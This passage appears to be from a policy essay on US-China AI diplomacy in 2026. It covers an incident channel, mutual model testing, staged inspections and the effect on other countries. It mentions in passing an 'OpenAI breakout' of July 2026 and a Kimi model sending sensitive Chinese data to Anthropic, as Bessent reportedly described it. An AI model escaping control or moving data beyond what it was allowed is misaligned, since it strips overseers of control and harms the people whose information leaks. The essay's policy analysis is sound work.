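Xi visited Washington that week. He said the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", while Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then published nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They had agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. The passages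 on AI contain no promise to test each other's models or admit inspectors.

The channel is still an outline. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel will need a duty officer with authority to reply, and a definition of an incident. The two sides could usefully discuss whether Washington should have told Beijing about the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, and how soon.

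Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", because it starts from shared vulnerabilities. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

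Beijing may have its own reasons to want better tests. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent telling "The Axios Show" that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their country's open models were. He mentioned an incident in which Moonshot's Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, so it deserves some caution, but a government that worries about losing control of information has good reason to find out what its companies' models do.

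The closest either government has come to mutual testing is a remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a dinner in New York on November 10. He expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would still test its own models. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation while managing differences, 凤凰网 reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

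Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden made a similar promise in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither mutual testing nor auditors in commercial labs could verify the new agreement, because it concerns how armed forces use their own systems. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

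Brown reports that Bessent told Axios American model reviews are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab ignores safety concerns. Unless Washington compels its labs to submit models, it can't promise Beijing that they will. Beijing has reacted sharply to American calls for a coordinated slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Both were responding to a plan that combined cooperation with continued chip controls, so their reactions don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal inspection rights.

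### Four views of what is possible

**Access is feasible once leaders want it.** The AI Frontiers essay takes this view, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on something similar. Governments have already overcome most of the legal obstacles above for chemical plants and accounting firms. A handful of companies make the chips, and the labs already keep the logs. Leaders can change their minds faster than engineers can design new hardware. American and Soviet inspectors began work outside each other's missile factories less than seven months after the INF Treaty was signed. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says a formal agreement may be nearly impossible. But she thinks Trump and Xi could "create political space" just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

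Political will depends partly on how the inspections are designed, though this view treats the two as separate. Leaders are more likely to want an agreement if they would give up little under its inspections, and they would give up a great deal under whole-lab inspection. The negotiations that led to the INF Treaty also began six years before the signing.

**Technology that protects secrets must come first.** Harack et al. and Baker et al. provide the best support for this position, although both would start some measures earlier. A government that fears losing its secrets will obstruct inspectors even when it has kept the rules, as Iraq did, and the other side will take the obstruction as evidence of guilt. If the agreement then collapsed, both governments could be left more suspicious than before. Hardware that reveals only whether a lab complied could let them accept checks they would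 otherwise have to refuse.

The two governments would need to cooperate to build trusted hardware, because neither would trust a chip that only the other had examined. If they wait for that hardware before they start working together, neither will get it. Waiting is also dangerous if models become much more capable in the meantime.

**Only exchanges of methods and warnings are realistic.** Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is the most developed version of this view. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Exchanges need no treaty and little trust, because a better test for dangerous biology helps the country that receives it even if the other country is cheating elsewhere. They also introduce the people who would have to speak to each other in an emergency. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China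 AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former US officials say talks also give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses.

But such exchanges do not restrain anyone. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks an alert system would be easy to achieve but told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition itself. He also pointed out that the alert system leaves out the companies, which would be the first to know about most incidents.

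**An agreement would be exploited, or would give away a lead.** This objection is closest to the Trump administration's position. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Trump has often declared that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and that Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Inspections are weakest at undeclared sites, which a secretive one-party state may find easier to hide. The leading country also has more to lose if both sides grant equal access, and a violation might be discovered only after the violator had caught up.

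Beijing has a similar fear, as the country that is behind. Lim and Kok report that it objects to measures that could stop China from catching up. A joint limit signed while the United States is ahead could keep China in second place, and chip controls might continue. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's zero-sum thinking as the main problem.

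An agreement can't both shrink and preserve the American lead, so at least one government must be wrong about its likely effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lead is eight months and both sides stop for a year. If the follower gains three months from what its inspectors learn and two from a secret project, the lead falls to three months. If both had raced instead and the follower had closed four months of the gap by imitation, the lead would be four months, so the leader would do slightly better by racing. But if both sides protected secrets well enough that the follower gained only one month from inspections, the agreement would leave a lead of five months, and the leader would do better under it. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, but that figure doesn't show how many months behind they are.

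Tests could narrow these disagreements. A realistic attempt to steal a lab's secrets would show how much inspectors could add to what spies already know. Trying to hide a small project from friendly inspectors would show how far a government could exploit an agreement, and attacks on prototype enclaves would show how soon protective hardware might be ready. These tests would not settle how much risk a government should accept to avoid a race.

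### Would small steps lead anywhere?

Governments could begin with the easiest measures and expand access as they gain experience. So far, the talks have produced only an expectation of the measure in the first row of the table below.

| Step | What each side gives up | Main legal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods | Some knowledge of what it considers dangerous | None, if the methods are already public |
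| Test public models together | Control over how the results look | None |
| Send observers to each other's tests | Secret questions and early knowledge of failures | US export licences, Chinese official approval |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Surprise, and some risk of imitation | Power to make labs submit models |
| Make short visits to answer one agreed question | A limited view of records | Warrants, immunity and exemptions from secrecy laws |
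| Host resident auditors | A lasting view of the lab's work | The same, on a permanent basis |

Both sides learn to work together through the early steps, but these steps are weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China would keep a serious agreement. Suppose also that China would share test methods with 95 per cent probability if it meant to keep the agreement and 90 per cent if it meant to cheat, since sharing them requires little sacrifice. After receiving the methods, the United States should raise its estimate only to 51 per cent. If the corresponding probabilities for admitting resident auditors were 70 and 10 per cent, their admission should raise the estimate from 50 to 88 per cent. The same reasoning applies to China's estimate of whether the United States would keep the agreement.

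A step builds trust when taking it would hurt a cheater. Joint tests of public models only partly meet this condition. Each side would have to let the other publish bad results about its companies, which a government interested only in propaganda would resist. Kimi K3 and an American open-weight model from Nvidia or Google would be sensible choices for a trial, because neither developer would have to reveal anything new. Testers from each side could run the same tests and publish every disagreement.

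Small steps can also substitute for larger ones. Regular meetings would let both governments claim progress while their labs continued to race, which would suit whichever side is ahead. The international network of institutes took most of two years to agree on voluntary guidance. If each of the six steps took that long, resident auditors would arrive after about 12 years.

The two governments could avoid much of this delay by preparing several steps at once. Lawyers could draft the warrant procedure and the secrecy exemptions while testers compared methods, and engineers could build a shared test site before anyone agreed to send it an unreleased model. Each step could have a deadline, after which both governments would have to say publicly whether they would take the next one. A refusal would reveal stalled talks before another year was lost.

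Chen told Ng, commenting on the Shenzhen summit, that the two sides may want to start with something relatively easy, because early results can build trust. That is reasonable for farm trade, which was his example. But AI changes while officials negotiate, so a modest step agreed after three years may apply to models that no longer matter.

### What about everyone else?

An agreement between the United States and China would also affect countries that never signed it. If both stopped the forbidden work for two years, a lab elsewhere that was two years behind could catch up. Even a lab further behind might attract researchers and investors who wanted to continue that work. Both governments would then face pressure at home to abandon the limit.

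The two governments could together make this difficult. Advanced AI chips depend on suppliers in very few places, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If those suppliers cooperated, the two governments could arrange for new chips to go only to data centres that accepted the same inspections. Export rules for nuclear equipment are similar, since the main suppliers require buyers to accept IAEA safeguards. This condition would be much harder to apply to chips that other countries already own.

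Smaller states would have reason to resent the arrangement, because two countries would inspect everyone's data centres while the others had no right to inspect theirs. Many governments without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades. The two powers could offer other countries the test results, places for observers and access to the safer models. Those benefits would matter to governments that cannot test American and Chinese AI well themselves but whose citizens already use it.

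Some countries would have to be involved from the start. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Chinese auditors could not work inside one of America's leading labs without British consent. Many American companies also run data centres abroad, and the host countries could insist on sending their own observers. This might make the inspections more credible to others, but it would also let more people see the companies' secrets.

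Neither mutual testing nor embedded auditors can control models that are already public. As Bessent told Axios, anyone in the world can import a powerful Chinese model that has no guardrails. A group that has downloaded such a model can retrain it on its own machines, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing would send inspectors there. The two governments could still use the incident channel to warn each other about such groups, which is one reason to build it even if inspections never follow.
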